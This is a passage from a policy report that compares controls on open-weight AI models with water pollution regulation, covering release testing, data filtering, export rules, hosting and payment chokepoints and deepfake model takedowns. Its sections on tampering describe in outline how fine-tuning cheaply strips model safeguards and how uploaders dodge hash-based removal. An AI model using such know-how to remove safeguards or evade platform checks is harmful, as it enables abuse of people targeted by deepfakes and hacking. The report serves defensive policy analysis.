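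Some people also got around an early local ban. Spokane County, Washington, banned nearly all phosphates in dishwasher detergent in 2008. The Los Angeles Times' *Spokane smugglers make clean getaways* describes a resident who drove 45 minutes to Idaho for the old brands because the new ones cleaned poorly. A Costco manager in Idaho told The Spokesman-Review that detergent sales had risen about 10 percent. The state did little to enforce the ban, according to the Spokane Journal of Business.

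Lawn fertilizer is a closer match for farm runoff because rain washes it straight off the ground. Ann Arbor, Michigan, restricted phosphorus in lawn fertilizer from January 2007. The City of Ann Arbor's *Phosphorus Ordinance and Lawn Fertilizers* predicted that this could cut the phosphorus entering the Huron River by 22 percent. After one year, John Lehman, an ecologist at the University of Michigan, and colleagues compared river samples with data from earlier years and found statistically significant drops in phosphorus, averaging 28 percent. Phosphorus did not fall at a site upstream of the city, and nitrate, which the ordinance didn't restrict, showed no similar change. The ordinance is the likely cause, although the city was also teaching residents about runoff.

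Minnesota has better figures on sales. Its law generally lets homeowners use phosphorus only on new lawns or where a test shows that the grass needs it. According to EPA's *Nitrogen and Phosphorus Pollution Series* (2011), the phosphorus in lawn fertilizer sold there fell from 292 tons in 2003 to 68 tons in 2010. Stores expected customers to need phosphorus-free fertilizer, so they stocked it, and it cost no more than the low-phosphorus kind. A state evaluation in 2007 found that local governments had issued warnings but no fines, and it found no documented improvement in water quality.

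In the United States, a company generally can't sell a pesticide until it has supplied safety data and EPA has registered the product. EPA can limit a pesticide to trained users or end its sale. It ended sales of the insecticide diazinon for home and garden use in 2004, and US Geological Survey scientists later measured less of it in city streams. They also found more fipronil, a newer insecticide, so regulators have to examine the substitutes too.

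All these controls relied on fairly few manufacturers supplying millions of people. Customers could get a substitute that worked about as well, and most bought whatever local stores sold. Open-weight models also have few suppliers at the top, and a model that lacks information about making weapons would suit nearly all users. But a foreign model is as easy to download as an American one.

### Deciding whether to release a model

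Testing a model with its safeguards in place reveals little about the risks of an open-weight release, because users can change the model. Before releasing gpt-oss in August 2025, OpenAI trained private versions of it to be as capable as possible at dangerous biology and hacking tasks. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) report in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* that these versions did worse than o3, a closed OpenAI model that the company had rated below its "High" risk level.

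OpenAI also asked whether the release would significantly advance what open models could do in biology. On most tests, another open model already scored at or near the same level, according to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025). Both results contributed to the decision to release the weights.

The comparison with other open models measures marginal risk, so it can mislead when every developer relies on it. Ten releases in a row, each 5 percent more capable than the last, make the best open model 63 percent more capable. A fixed danger level avoids this problem, but OpenAI set the level and judged the results itself. Testers can also try only the methods they know for altering a model, and the weights will still be available when someone finds better ones.

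A developer can instead release a model in stages, for example by offering it as a service before posting the weights. Casper and colleagues point out that this lets a developer watch for unexpected uses and change its plans before the release becomes irreversible. OpenAI did something similar in 2019, when it released progressively larger versions of its GPT-2 text model over nine months. A trial period won't reveal everything, since a careful criminal has good reason to wait until the weights can be downloaded.

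Some developers, including OpenAI and Google, keep their most capable models closed and release only weaker ones. This limits the danger until another developer releases an equally capable model, which for hacking has recently taken four to seven months. Software companies can use even a short delay to fix flaws.

### Can developers leave dangerous knowledge out?

A model that refuses to answer a question may still be able to answer it. *TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) tested whether refusals withstood tampering in 21 open-weight models, including five with added defenses. Every model lost its safeguards to at least one kind of tampering while keeping most of its abilities.

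Data filtering is meant to keep a model from learning dangerous material. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on 550 billion tokens. They tested the models' knowledge with harmless questions about weapons-related biology.

A simple program flagged documents that contained at least two terms from a list of suspicious words. The strictest filter removed every flagged document, which was about 8 percent of the documents in the main phase of training and 9 percent in a shorter final phase. A milder version used a second program to check the flagged documents in the final phase, and removed only about 5 percent of that phase's documents. The two-stage filter used less than 1 percent as much computing as the training.

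The filtered models did about as well as an unfiltered one on general tests, but only about as well as random guessing on the harder version of the biology test. O'Brien and colleagues then retrained them on about 305 million tokens of biology papers for up to 10,000 steps, or small adjustments to the weights. The filtered models resisted this retraining much better than models with earlier safeguards, which usually fail within several hundred steps.

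Retraining on harmless data didn't bring the knowledge back either, although it quickly undid a safeguard the researchers had added after training. Filtering could therefore help the many people who would otherwise weaken a model's safeguards by accident when they modify it.

A filtered model can still use dangerous information that someone gives it, for example in a scientific paper. Adding another safeguard after training reduced this problem, but no combination that O'Brien and colleagues tried withstood every attack.

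Casper and colleagues conclude from the research so far that filtering works for broad fields of technical knowledge but not for general tendencies such as writing abuse. It is unclear whether it can work for hacking, because attackers and defenders need much of the same knowledge. Results also depend on how developers filter, and OpenAI's attempt with gpt-oss was ineffective.

### How long do these safeguards last?

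Two studies from 2026 suggest that developers can improve on filtering. In *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) built models with removable parts. They directed what the model learned from virology papers mainly into one part, and what it learned from cybersecurity papers into another. A developer could delete the virology part before releasing the weights and keep the complete model for approved researchers, who might need it to develop vaccines.

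In models with up to 5 billion parameters, deleting part of the model worked about as well as filtering the training text. It worked better than filtering when half the text had no subject labels, which matters because nobody can label everything on the internet correctly. In that test, filtered models learned the unwanted subjects as well as an ordinary model does with 85 percent of its training, compared with 60 percent for models with removable parts. Roland and colleagues tested resistance to retraining with only about 500,000 tokens, and they expect an attacker with much more data could recover some of the lost ability.

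The most impressive durability result came in November from *DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, 2026), which used medicine as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject. It filtered out medical text and also repeatedly trained the model to get worse at predicting some of it. The largest model, with about 1 billion parameters, then needed 2.09 million tokens of medical text to catch up with an unfiltered model, about 20 times the 0.10 million needed after filtering alone. For the smallest model the ratio was only 3, so the method may work better still on larger models.

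Even with this 20-fold increase, retraining takes little compute. By the rule of thumb from earlier, retraining on 2.09 million tokens takes 6 × (1.03 × 10^9) × (2.09 × 10^6), or about 1.3 × 10^16 operations, which one modern AI chip can do in about a minute. However, catching up at predicting medical text didn't fully restore the model's medical ability. Even after longer retraining, it did worse on medical questions than the model with filtering alone.

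Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, are more pessimistic. Protein models learn patterns in the building blocks of proteins, much as chatbots learn patterns in text. Scientists usually release them with open weights, and someone could misuse them to help design a dangerous virus. Maiwald and colleagues trained models of up to 3 billion parameters on data that excluded viral proteins. As the models got larger, the filtered ones improved only 36 percent as much as unfiltered ones at predicting the effects of mutations in viral proteins, but 99 percent as much for other proteins.

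The filter was selective, but retraining on the missing proteins restored the lost performance. The cost rose with model size, to at most about $80 of computing for the largest model. Maiwald and colleagues also estimate that someone could undo the *Deep Ignorance* filter for less than $100, since one retraining run takes about 10 hours on a chip that rents for $5 an hour.

These estimates assume that the attacker has suitable data and knows how to retrain a model. A filter could be a real obstacle for someone who lacks either. It won't stop a competent group, and one competent person can post a retrained model for everyone else to use. Özcan and colleagues, who favor a middle path between banning open weights and leaving them unregulated, want developers to build safeguards into their models but describe the methods as early-stage. At present these methods are worth using mainly because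 they cost little and prevent accidents.

### The dispute of July 2026

In mid-July, Moonshot introduced Kimi K3, an open-weight model that approached the performance of the best US models at a fraction of the cost, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the White House could sanction Chinese developers of open-weight models. A senior White House official accused Moonshot of training Kimi K3 by distilling another company's model, as SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic and Nvidia come out against blanket bans on open-weight AI models* (2026) reports.

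Twenty-five companies and organizations, including Nvidia, Microsoft and Meta, published the letter *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026) on July 24. More than 200 have signed a later version, including Google, Amazon and OpenAI.

The letter's signers argue that open weights let small companies and universities build on advanced models without paying for the best closed ones, and that open weights also create competition and keep customers from depending on one supplier. They acknowledge that a developer loses control of released weights and that altered versions are "difficult to trace or reverse". But they think defenders need models as capable as the attackers', and that outside researchers make open models safer by examining them. They warn that a few closed models would be single points of failure and would concentrate power in a few companies. They ask the government to help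 startups and researchers get computing power and to avoid "premature restrictions".

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, replied on July 27 that the company had never advocated a ban on open-weight models. He called models without dangerous capabilities a public good and agreed with the letter about access, competition and customers' control. He wrote that a ban on Chinese models would protect US AI companies from competition but would not stop criminals, who are unlikely to be legitimate US businesses. He instead wants to keep powerful chips out of China, crack down on large-scale distillation, and require safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open and closed.

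Amodei doubts that wide access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. In biology, for example, someone with a capable model might make a dangerous virus quickly, while developing and distributing a vaccine takes years.

*A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (Toh and Jain, 2026) goes further than testing and proposes that public bodies sort models into three tiers. Anyone could download the weights of models meant for learning. Users might have to register for more capable models used in research and business. The most capable models would have no public download, and approved organizations would use them through services that keep records and can cut off access. This would preserve most of the benefits of open weights. But if officials let even a few hundred registered users download a model, one of them could leak it, and others could then get it without registering.

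Critics of such rules, including David Sacks, an adviser to the Trump administration, warn that closed developers could use safety rules to keep competitors out, according to Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026). Researchers would also lose opportunities to study advanced models. Casper and colleagues note that the release of DeepSeek's R1 let outsiders study safety in a model close to the state of the art.

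Both sides have money at stake, since Anthropic sells access to closed models and Nvidia sells the chips that people use to run open ones. Still, the letter and the reply both oppose a ban and support targeted laws against improper distillation. They disagree mainly about whether the government should act before anyone has shown harm. The letter calls for protections tied to "real and demonstrated harms", whereas Amodei wants tests first.

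For a danger like a biological weapon, testing before release makes more sense, because nobody can withdraw the weights after the harm occurs. A narrow rule would also answer part of the objection about competition, since Amodei would exempt less capable models, such as those from startups and universities. But a mandatory test makes a difference only if the government can block the release of a model that fails, and that power amounts to a licensing system.

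### Could the United States license the release of weights?

A developer would probably challenge such a system in court. The First Amendment makes it especially hard for the government to impose a prior restraint, which is a requirement to get permission before publishing.

The closest court cases concern software. In the 1990s, federal export rules required Daniel Bernstein, a mathematician, to get a license before publishing the source code of an encryption program. In 1999 the Ninth Circuit ruled for Bernstein, holding that the code was speech and that the rules gave officials too much discretion. The decision isn't binding precedent, because the court withdrew it so that more judges could rehear the case. The government then relaxed the rules. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), the Sixth Circuit also held that the First Amendment protects source code, because programmers use it to exchange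 ideas.

Courts still allow some limits on code. In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), the Second Circuit upheld an order against posting a program that unlocked copy-protected DVDs. The court accepted that the program was speech but found that the order targeted what the program did.

No US court seems to have decided whether weights are speech. Nobody can read billions of weights the way programmers read source code, so a judge might see posting them as more like distributing a machine. But researchers publish weights to share their results, and others learn from studying them.

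Whether a licensing law survived a First Amendment challenge would depend largely on how Congress wrote it. A rule that applied to any model able to break into computers would resemble the order in *Corley*. A rule that made developers delete all text on certain subjects from their training data would be harder to defend because it would target content. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), a case about film censorship, the Supreme Court required prompt decisions and quick review by a judge. A licensing law for weights would be safer with the same protections and clear technical standards.

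The First Amendment could also complicate a ban on foreign weights. A foreign company operating abroad has no First Amendment rights, but Americans have some right to receive information from other countries. In *Lamont v. Postmaster General* (1965), the Supreme Court struck down a law that made people ask the post office in writing before it would deliver communist propaganda from abroad.

### What about Chinese models?

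A US licensing law would be hardest to enforce against foreign companies like Moonshot and Z.ai. The US government could punish them through trade rules. According to SiliconANGLE, the Commerce Department considered putting several Chinese AI companies on its Entity List in 2025, which would in effect have required US businesses to get a license to use their models. Such a rule would mostly affect companies that try to follow the law, because a criminal could still download the weights from a foreign website.

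Limits on chips and distillation would make it harder for Chinese developers to train such models in the first place. Amodei expects chip controls to reduce the risk from open weights indirectly. But as training becomes more efficient, developers can reach the same ability with fewer chips, so these controls are more likely to delay capable Chinese models than to prevent them.

China could also restrict the supply of open-weight models. Since 2020, its list of controlled technology exports has included some kinds of AI. In January 2026, its Commerce Ministry said it would review whether Meta's purchase of Manus, an AI company founded in China, complied with export rules. That review concerned the sale of a company, and Moonshot was still releasing weights in November. If China did restrict new releases, it would probably do so to keep its technology from competitors. Fewer new models would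 reach criminals, but people could still use the models already released.

A shared interest in safety might achieve more. In its reply, Anthropic says that testing would have to be global to work and suggests that China might cooperate against biological weapons, since a pandemic would threaten China too.

### How much does switching matter?

Suppose people attempt 10,000 harmful acts a year with open-weight models. A new safeguard stops 80 percent of misuse on the models that have it, but the developers who adopt it supply only 40 percent of downloads. If misuse is proportional to downloads, people make 4,000 of the attempts with protected models, and the safeguard stops 3,200 of them. The remaining 6,800 of the original 10,000 go ahead, so misuse falls by 32 percent.

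Now suppose that everyone the safeguard stops switches to an unprotected model that works equally well. All 3,200 acts go ahead after all, and misuse doesn't fall. In general:

reduction in misuse = share of downloads covered × share of misuse stopped × share of blocked users who don't switch

| Blocked users who switch | Reduction if the safeguard covers 40% of downloads | Reduction if it covers 90% of downloads |
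|---|---|---|
| None | 32% | 72% |
| Half | 16% | 36% |
| All | 0% | 0% |

Persuading more developers to adopt the safeguard helps a lot if few people switch to unprotected models. If everyone switches, it achieves nothing until no good unprotected model is left. Many of Spokane's residents presumably didn't bother to switch because it meant a 45-minute drive, but someone with a fast internet connection only has to download a different file.

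Safeguards on the best models also reduce misuse more when the unprotected models are much weaker. If only half of the 3,200 acts succeed with the weaker models, misuse falls by 16 percent even though everyone switches to them. Safeguards are more likely to help against hacking than against fake sexual images, for which old models still work well.

People who cause harm by accident are unlikely to switch models, because they don't know they are causing harm. A small company that retrains a filtered model for customer service has no reason to look for one trained on information about viruses. The 32 percent estimate may be about right for accidental harm, but zero is a closer estimate for someone planning an attack.

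## Can hosts, cloud providers and payment firms limit harm after release?

Once people have downloaded a model's weights, its developer can't control what they do with the model, but most of these users still depend on other companies. Firm D, the five-person company that trains Lab B's model not to refuse requests, needs a site to download the model from, chips to run it on, a web host and a way to take payments. Any company that provides one of these can turn Firm D away if it finds out what Firm D is doing.

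### Who can see what?

| Step | Company involved | What it can see | What it can refuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Download | Repository | The file, its description, the uploader's account, download records | To host the file, or to let anonymous users download it |
| Alteration | Training service or cloud provider | The customer's account and payments; a training service also sees the training pictures or text | The training job or the customer |
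| Running on rented chips | Cloud provider | The account, the payments and the amount of computing, but not normally the requests | The customer |
| Running through an inference service | Inference service | Every request and answer | A request, a customer or a whole model |
| Running on one's own computer | None | Nothing | Nothing |
| Offering a public service | Web host, app store, search engine, login provider | The site or app and its advertising | To keep it online or send it visitors |
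| Taking payment | Card network, payment processor | The seller, the amounts and customers' complaints | To process the payments |

Model downloads pass through very few companies. In *NVIDIA to Acquire Hugging Face*, Huang (2026), as Nvidia's chief executive, announced a deal to buy Hugging Face for $12.93 billion. He said that more than 18 million people use it to share over 3 million models. *Deepfakes on Demand* found that Civitai hosted the overwhelming majority of models that imitate real people.

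Many people who alter models also rely on a company to do it. Civitai trains add-on files for its users on rented chips. *Customization under Fire* (2026), a study of how attackers could hide malicious behavior in such files, cites a figure of 868,069 files a month from Runpod, a company that rents out chips. Runpod has a commercial reason to publicize a large number, and most of the files probably copy an art style or a fictional character.

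The market for rented computers is a little less concentrated. Amazon, Microsoft and Google took just over 60 percent of worldwide spending on cloud infrastructure in 2025, by Synergy Research Group's estimates, but modifiers can also rent from dozens of smaller firms like Runpod. Services offered to the public depend on big companies too. In July 2025 the publication Indicator examined 85 nudification sites and found that Amazon or Cloudflare provided hosting or content delivery for 62 of them, and that 54 had used Google's login system. Visa and Mastercard carry most card payments outside China.

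Even people who run models at home mostly rely on the same software. *Open at the Edge, Captured at the Center* (Lee, Li and Widder, 2026) studies llama.cpp, a free program that runs compressed models on ordinary computers and underlies popular tools such as Ollama and LM Studio. Its founding team joined Hugging Face in February 2026. If Nvidia completes its purchase of Hugging Face, one company will sell most of the world's AI chips, own the main model repository and employ llama.cpp's core developers. But llama.cpp works offline and anyone can copy it, so its developers can't see what people do with it or switch it off.

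### What happened when companies acted?

In May 2025 Civitai banned models of real people, citing new laws and pressure from payment companies, according to 404 Media's *Civitai Ban of Real People Content Deals Major Blow*. Its card processor dropped it that month anyway because the site still allowed other sexual content. No law had required the payment companies to do this, but they had power over Civitai because it wanted to accept card payments.

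Civitai later deleted at least 50,000 models of real people, according to Laura Wagner and Eva Cetinic of the University of Zurich. But it gave uploaders some warning, and users organized on Discord to save copies. 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People* found that these users had put more than 5,000 of the banned models on Hugging Face under names like "Test model". A separate website lets visitors look up a model by its old name and links to the copy.

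Civitai identifies each file by its hash, a digital fingerprint, and the archivists' website uses the same hashes. Hugging Face could therefore find exact copies automatically by comparing its files' hashes with those of the files Civitai deleted. Uploaders could evade this check by changing a single weight in each file, which would give it a new hash, but they would have to alter thousands of files and update their index.

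Some of the activity seems to have moved to the message board 4chan. *It Takes a Forum* (2026) found a brief rise in the sharing of models and tools there in July and August 2025, two months after Civitai's ban. One user recommended a skilled model maker who, "because he is American", shared files only by torrent, which passes a file directly between users' computers. If that is true, fear of the law changed how this person distributed models but didn't stop him. SeaArt, another AI image site, has published a guide to finding deleted Civitai models. *Monet* (2026), a study of image models made for harmful services, lists the guide among its sources.

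*From Celebrities to Anyone* (2026), another study of 4chan, found that 98.7 percent of the sexual image models people shared there were on a single public archive. Nearly all had first appeared on Hugging Face or Civitai. The original site had deleted 63 percent of them at least once, but people could still download them from the archive. The study concludes that repositories should focus on stopping harmful models before publication. Because one archive holds almost all of these models, a regulator who can reach its host may also be able to restrict access to them.

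None of these studies measured how many people stopped making fakes. Based on the two minimum counts, about a tenth of the deleted models reappeared on Hugging Face. Use may have fallen a lot if casual users didn't know where to look, or very little if the archivists saved the most popular models first.

A company that provides technical services can shut down a whole site. Mr. DeepFakes, then the best-known site for sexual deepfakes, closed in May 2025 and said that a critical service provider had permanently cut it off. *How to Stop Playing Whack-a-Mole* (2026), which maps the companies behind such images, notes that people also paid others on the site to make fakes. The closure therefore took customers away from the makers as well as removing videos.

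Nudification services have been harder to close. In August 2025, 47 attorneys general asked payment companies to stop serving sellers of deepfake tools, but most of the biggest sites were still online when the EU's ban began in December 2026. Sites can switch hosts or payment processors, and some have hidden their sales behind websites that claim to sell something else.

Hugging Face has a direct role in some of this harm because it also runs models for visitors. Its users build small apps called Spaces, which anyone can open in a browser. In a letter on the website of the Joint Economic Committee (2026), Senator Maggie Hassan describes tests by AI Forensics, a watchdog group. Seven of nine highly ranked image-editing Spaces undressed a woman in an image in response to a six-word request. Of almost 500 Spaces, 3 percent showed signs of checking the images they produced, and none checked what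 users asked for.

AI Forensics also set up its own Spaces, which it did not advertise for sexual content, and 73 percent of the requests they received were sexual. More than 80 percent of the sexual requests were to undress or sexualize someone, and nearly 7 percent involved a minor.

Hugging Face reportedly said it was technically unable to filter requests or images across the whole platform. That is plausible for a single filter, since each Space is a program that someone else wrote. But the company could require every image-editing Space to have its own filter, and remove any Space that fails a test as simple as this one. *Hugging Face confronté au problème des modèles IA* (Loupia, 2026) reports that France's high commissioner for children referred the findings to the European Commission, a police reporting service and the French media regulator.

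Deciding which models to remove is harder when the danger is hacking. In October Hugging Face took down a version of GLM-5.3 that was described in its name as "for offensive cyber". Stokel-Walker (2026) found in *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* that the same uploader still offered another version of GLM-5.3 with its safeguards removed, and that other users offered models explicitly for attacks. In July the site had more than 6,500 models labelled as having had their safeguards removed.

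Hugging Face's policy forbids models designed to break into systems, but it's unclear whether that includes models that will answer anything. Philipp Emanuel Weidmann, who makes a tool for removing safeguards, says it merely turns a model into "an answering machine". Alan Woodward, a security expert at the University of Surrey, accepts that determined criminals could remove the safeguards themselves, but says that offering the result to everyone is different. The difference matters most for criminals with little skill. But if Hugging Face removes only models with incriminating names, uploaders will choose less obvious ones.

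### Which rules already apply?

Most removal duties cover what people make with models rather than the models themselves. The US Take It Down Act requires platforms to remove nonconsensual intimate images, but not the models that can generate them. The EU's Digital Services Act is broader because it applies to illegal content in general, which could include a model that is illegal to supply. A host that learns it is storing illegal content must act quickly or risk losing its protection from liability. If it removes something, it must also tell the uploader why.

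Cloud companies in the United States have fewer duties. In January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed requiring them to verify the identities of foreign customers and report those that trained large models, but it appears never to have finalized the rule.

Export controls now require some checks on cloud customers too. In January 2026 the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security changed how it reviews license applications for some advanced chips (*Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities*, 2026). Exporters must give the government a list of intended cloud customers from China and several other countries and verify that customer identity checks are in place, according to *Nvidia Chips Get Green Light for China with Strings Attached*.

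A broader rule took effect on November 19. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) aims to stop Chinese companies from renting chips they aren't allowed to buy. It requires a license to send advanced chips to a data center if the exporter knows the center will provide significant computing power to companies based in China or in other countries under a US arms embargo. A data center that later takes on such customers needs a license too. Officials decide on license applications case by case. Computing for shopping or social media recommendations is exempt.

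Data centers that already serve these customers have 90 days, until mid-February, to get a license. Overseas data centers must identify their end users, according to ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026). The rule also requires licenses for most shipments of advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, which the government thinks are more likely to pass the chips on. The public can comment until January 19, so the terms may still change.

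The threshold shows whom the rule is meant for. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives it as 12 million units of total processing performance, which is a chip's speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works with. An Nvidia H100, a common AI chip, scores about 989 × 16, or roughly 15,800:

chips needed to reach the threshold = 12,000,000 ÷ 15,800 ≈ 760

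Running at 40 percent of their top speed, 760 of these chips would take about four months to train a model like DeepSeek's V3. Training V3 not to refuse requests would take about an hour and a half of one chip's time, based on the earlier estimate of 2.2 × 10^18 operations. The rule could slow companies like Moonshot and Z.ai as they train their next open-weight models, but it doesn't affect modifiers like Firm D.

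The threshold applies to a single data center or to several that work together as one, so a Chinese company might rent 700 chips in each of four unconnected data centers without triggering it. That would be a poor way to train one large model, because the chips would have to exchange data constantly, but a good way to run a finished model for customers.

The same rule formally repeals a 2025 control on exporting model weights. The government had never enforced that control, which also exempted published weights. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) argues that export controls can still reduce the risks if governments apply them at the right points in the chain. Chips are a better point of control than weights because they can't be downloaded.

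Identity checks can be difficult even for a large company. When the Commerce Department barred foreigners from two of Anthropic's models in June, Anthropic couldn't verify each user's nationality in real time, so it disabled the models for everyone. The government lifted the restriction nearly three weeks later, after Anthropic agreed to more safeguards, according to *Why Washington's AI Export Control Couldn't Hold* (2026). Checking the ownership of a company that rents hundreds of chips should be much easier than checking millions of users.

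### What else has the US government considered?

The Trump administration considered an executive order requiring US companies that host Chinese models to guarantee the models' security and accept liability if someone later compromised the systems. Officials also drafted rules against Chinese open models under laws meant to protect supply chains. *The U.S. May Not Ban Chinese AI* (2026), which relays reporting by Axios, says these ideas stalled because some officials worried about innovation. By July several of those officials had left, and the administration reportedly preferred to discourage Chinese models gradually through government purchasing rules, warnings and the threat of trade restrictions.

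As described, host liability would cover spying and sabotage, such as a hidden flaw that lets an outsider into a customer's network, but it wouldn't compensate a woman whose neighbor used a hosted Chinese model to make a fake nude of her. It would also make Chinese models more expensive to host. Suppose a service earns $2 million a year from hosting a Chinese model and estimates a 1 percent annual chance of a $500 million claim. Its expected loss from claims is $5 million a year, so it will probably drop the model. Customers with their own chips could still download the model and run it without the host's filters and logs.

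Congress is considering broader controls on renting chips. The House has passed a bill that would extend export law to cover remote access to chips, and senators have proposed that the Commerce Department track chips after their sale, but neither measure has become law.

### Which harms still need a company?

Whether someone needs to rent hardware depends mainly on how much memory the model takes up:

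memory in bytes = parameters × bits per parameter ÷ 8

Llama.cpp can run models whose weights have been compressed to 4 bits each. At 4 bits, a model with 7 billion parameters takes 3.5 gigabytes, which fits on an ordinary laptop. A model with a trillion parameters, about the size of Moonshot's Kimi K2, takes 500 gigabytes. Running it requires at least seven data-center chips with 80 gigabytes each, so most people who want to run such a model have to rent the chips.

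| Harm | Can a home computer do it? | Companies still involved |
|---|---|---|
| Selling fake nudes to the public | Yes | Web hosts, search engines, app stores, payment firms |
| Making a fake nude of a classmate | Yes | A repository, and a social network if the maker posts the image |
| Making child abuse images in private | Yes | At most a repository |
| Scam calls to thousands of people | Yes | Phone companies and banks |
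| Hacking with the strongest open models | Rarely | A cloud provider or inference service, perhaps abroad |
| Getting help with a biological weapon | Depends on the model | Perhaps a cloud provider, for a few hours |

Payment and advertising are better targets than hardware for stopping nudification services. If a good home graphics card makes one image every 10 seconds, it can make 8,640 a day, so a site that sells 100,000 images a day needs only 12 cards, which its owner could keep at home. But the site still has to attract thousands of paying strangers, which it can't do in secret.

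For hacking, the hardware matters more. A criminal who wants the strongest open model has to use a cloud provider or an inference service, which could check the customer's identity or respond to complaints about attacks from its network. The criminal can instead go to a less careful company abroad, use a stolen account or break into someone else's computers, but each of these takes time or money and risks exposure. Providers may lose this control as small models improve, because a task that needs rented chips today may run on a laptop in a few years.

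Water regulators have also tried to work through the companies and public bodies that farmers depend on. Denmark could check whether farmers kept to its nitrogen quotas because fertilizer dealers reported their sales. A model repository is a weaker checkpoint than a dealer because users need to download a model only once. Cloud providers are more like dealers, since customers have to keep paying for computing. An inference service somewhat resembles the Iowa drainage districts, because all its customers' requests pass through it, as farm runoff passes through the districts' drains. Unlike the districts, which had no power over how farmers used fertilizer, an inference service can refuse a request.

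Using that power reduces customers' privacy. A hospital may rent its own chips so that no other company reads its patients' records. If cloud providers had to inspect what runs on those chips, the hospital would lose much of its reason to use an open-weight model. Identity checks are less intrusive because the provider records who rented the computer but not what they did with it. But they create a list of customers that thieves can steal and governments can demand, which is a serious risk for dissidents and journalists.

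Repositories will also remove some harmless models. *Video Deepfake Abuse* (2025) found over 29,000 models on Civitai and Hugging Face by searching for words such as "undress", "teen" and "realistic", but it notes that a single word doesn't prove a model's purpose. A filter based on such words would remove many harmless models, and it would also miss harmful copies with neutral names such as "Test model".

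Suppose 3,000 of Hugging Face's 3 million models are designed for abuse, and an automatic filter flags 90 percent of them and 1 percent of the rest. The filter would flag 2,700 harmful models and almost 30,000 harmless ones, so if the company deleted every flagged model, about 92 percent of the deletions would be mistakes. If employees instead spent 10 minutes reviewing each flagged model, the work would take about 5,400 hours, or a year for three people. Hugging Face, which is worth $12.93 billion, can afford that, but a small repository might not be able to.

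Human reviewers can be inconsistent too. 404 Media's *Hugging Face Removes Singing AI Models of Xi Jinping* reports that Hugging Face took down models that made China's president sing but kept similar models of President Joe Biden. A co-founder said one model was removed because making models for "political purposes" broke the terms of some underlying software. China was blocking Hugging Face at the time, which gave the company a commercial reason to avoid offending the Chinese government. Larger platforms in the EU must let uploaders appeal removals, and a similar right elsewhere would let political satirists challenge decisions like this one.

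## When is it better to protect the people exposed than to control the users?

A town downstream of thousands of farms can remove the pollution from its own drinking water, or pay the people upstream to pollute less, without waiting for someone to regulate the farms. Des Moines does the first and New York City does the second, and in both places water customers pay. Similar defenses against AI misuse don't depend on finding the people who run a model.

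### Des Moines cleans its water

Central Iowa Water Works supplies more than 600,000 people in and around Des Moines. When nitrate in its rivers rises above the federal limit of 10 milligrams per liter, one of its plants passes water through a material that swaps the nitrate for a harmless substance. According to Central Iowa Water Works (2026), the plant ran this treatment for 193 days in 2026. The previous record was 177 days, in 2015.

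Iowa Public Radio's *High nitrate levels prompt a lawn watering ban for 600,000 people* (2026) puts the cost at $16,000 a day at full capacity. Even at that rate, 193 days cost about $3.1 million, or roughly $5 per person. In June the utility said its water still met every standard.

The equipment costs much more. Iowa Public Radio (2025) reported that the utility planned to spend $344 million over seven years to expand its treatment capacity by 25 percent. That is about $570 per person, though the new plants will also remove other contaminants. In June 2026 the utility also banned lawn watering for the second summer in a row, because the plants were struggling to keep up with high demand and high nitrate.

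Treatment protects the utility's customers but not the river or other towns. Iowa had 36 nitrate violations in drinking water in 2025, more than twice as many as in 2024, according to Iowa Public Radio's *Iowa had twice the drinking water violations for nitrate in 2025* (2026).

### New York pays people upstream

About 90 percent of New York City's water comes from reservoirs in the Catskill and Delaware watersheds. In 1989 the EPA told cities that draw water from rivers and lakes either to filter it or to prove that the source was clean and well protected. Official estimates collected by the city's Independent Budget Office put the cost of a filtration plant at $6 billion to $10 billion. Running it would cost hundreds of millions of dollars a year, according to *Testimony of Lisa Garcia Commissioner New York City Department of Environmental Protection* (Garcia, 2026).

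In 1990 New York City drafted rules that would have restricted farming in its watershed. After farmers and towns objected, it withdrew the rules and offered to pay for a voluntary program instead. The National Academies' *Review of the New York City Watershed Protection Program* (2020) describes the wider agreement that followed in 1997. The city promised to buy land only from willing sellers and to pay for local projects, the towns accepted enforceable rules against pollution, and EPA let the city keep supplying unfiltered water.

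New York City has spent or committed about $2.9 billion, according to its environmental department's *The Future of Filtration Avoidance* (2026). Up to 2019, about $1.24 billion, roughly half the total, went to sewage plants and septic systems, although people often cite the agreement as a case of paying for nature. Another $574 million went to land purchases and $253 million to the farm program.

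Spending on sewage treatment had the clearest results. The National Academies found that phosphorus from treatment plants in the main watershed fell by more than 90 percent. The results on farms are harder to judge. More than 90 percent of the larger farms joined the program, but it doesn't regularly measure the water that leaves them, and phosphorus in the soil has fallen only slowly. On farms that changed what their cows ate, phosphorus in the manure fell by 31.5 percent in 2018. According to the National Academies, that was a reduction of about 2,900 kilograms in a year, while about 78,000 kilograms flowed into the reservoir downstream.

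The city may still have to build the plant. NYC DEP considers this "more and more likely", mainly because chlorine reacts with plant matter in the water to form harmful chemicals, and heavier storms wash in more plant matter. The waiver comes up for renewal in 2027. Still, if building the plant means borrowing $10 billion at 4 percent, each year of delay saves $400 million in interest, about four times the program's average annual cost.

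### Why could New York make this bargain?

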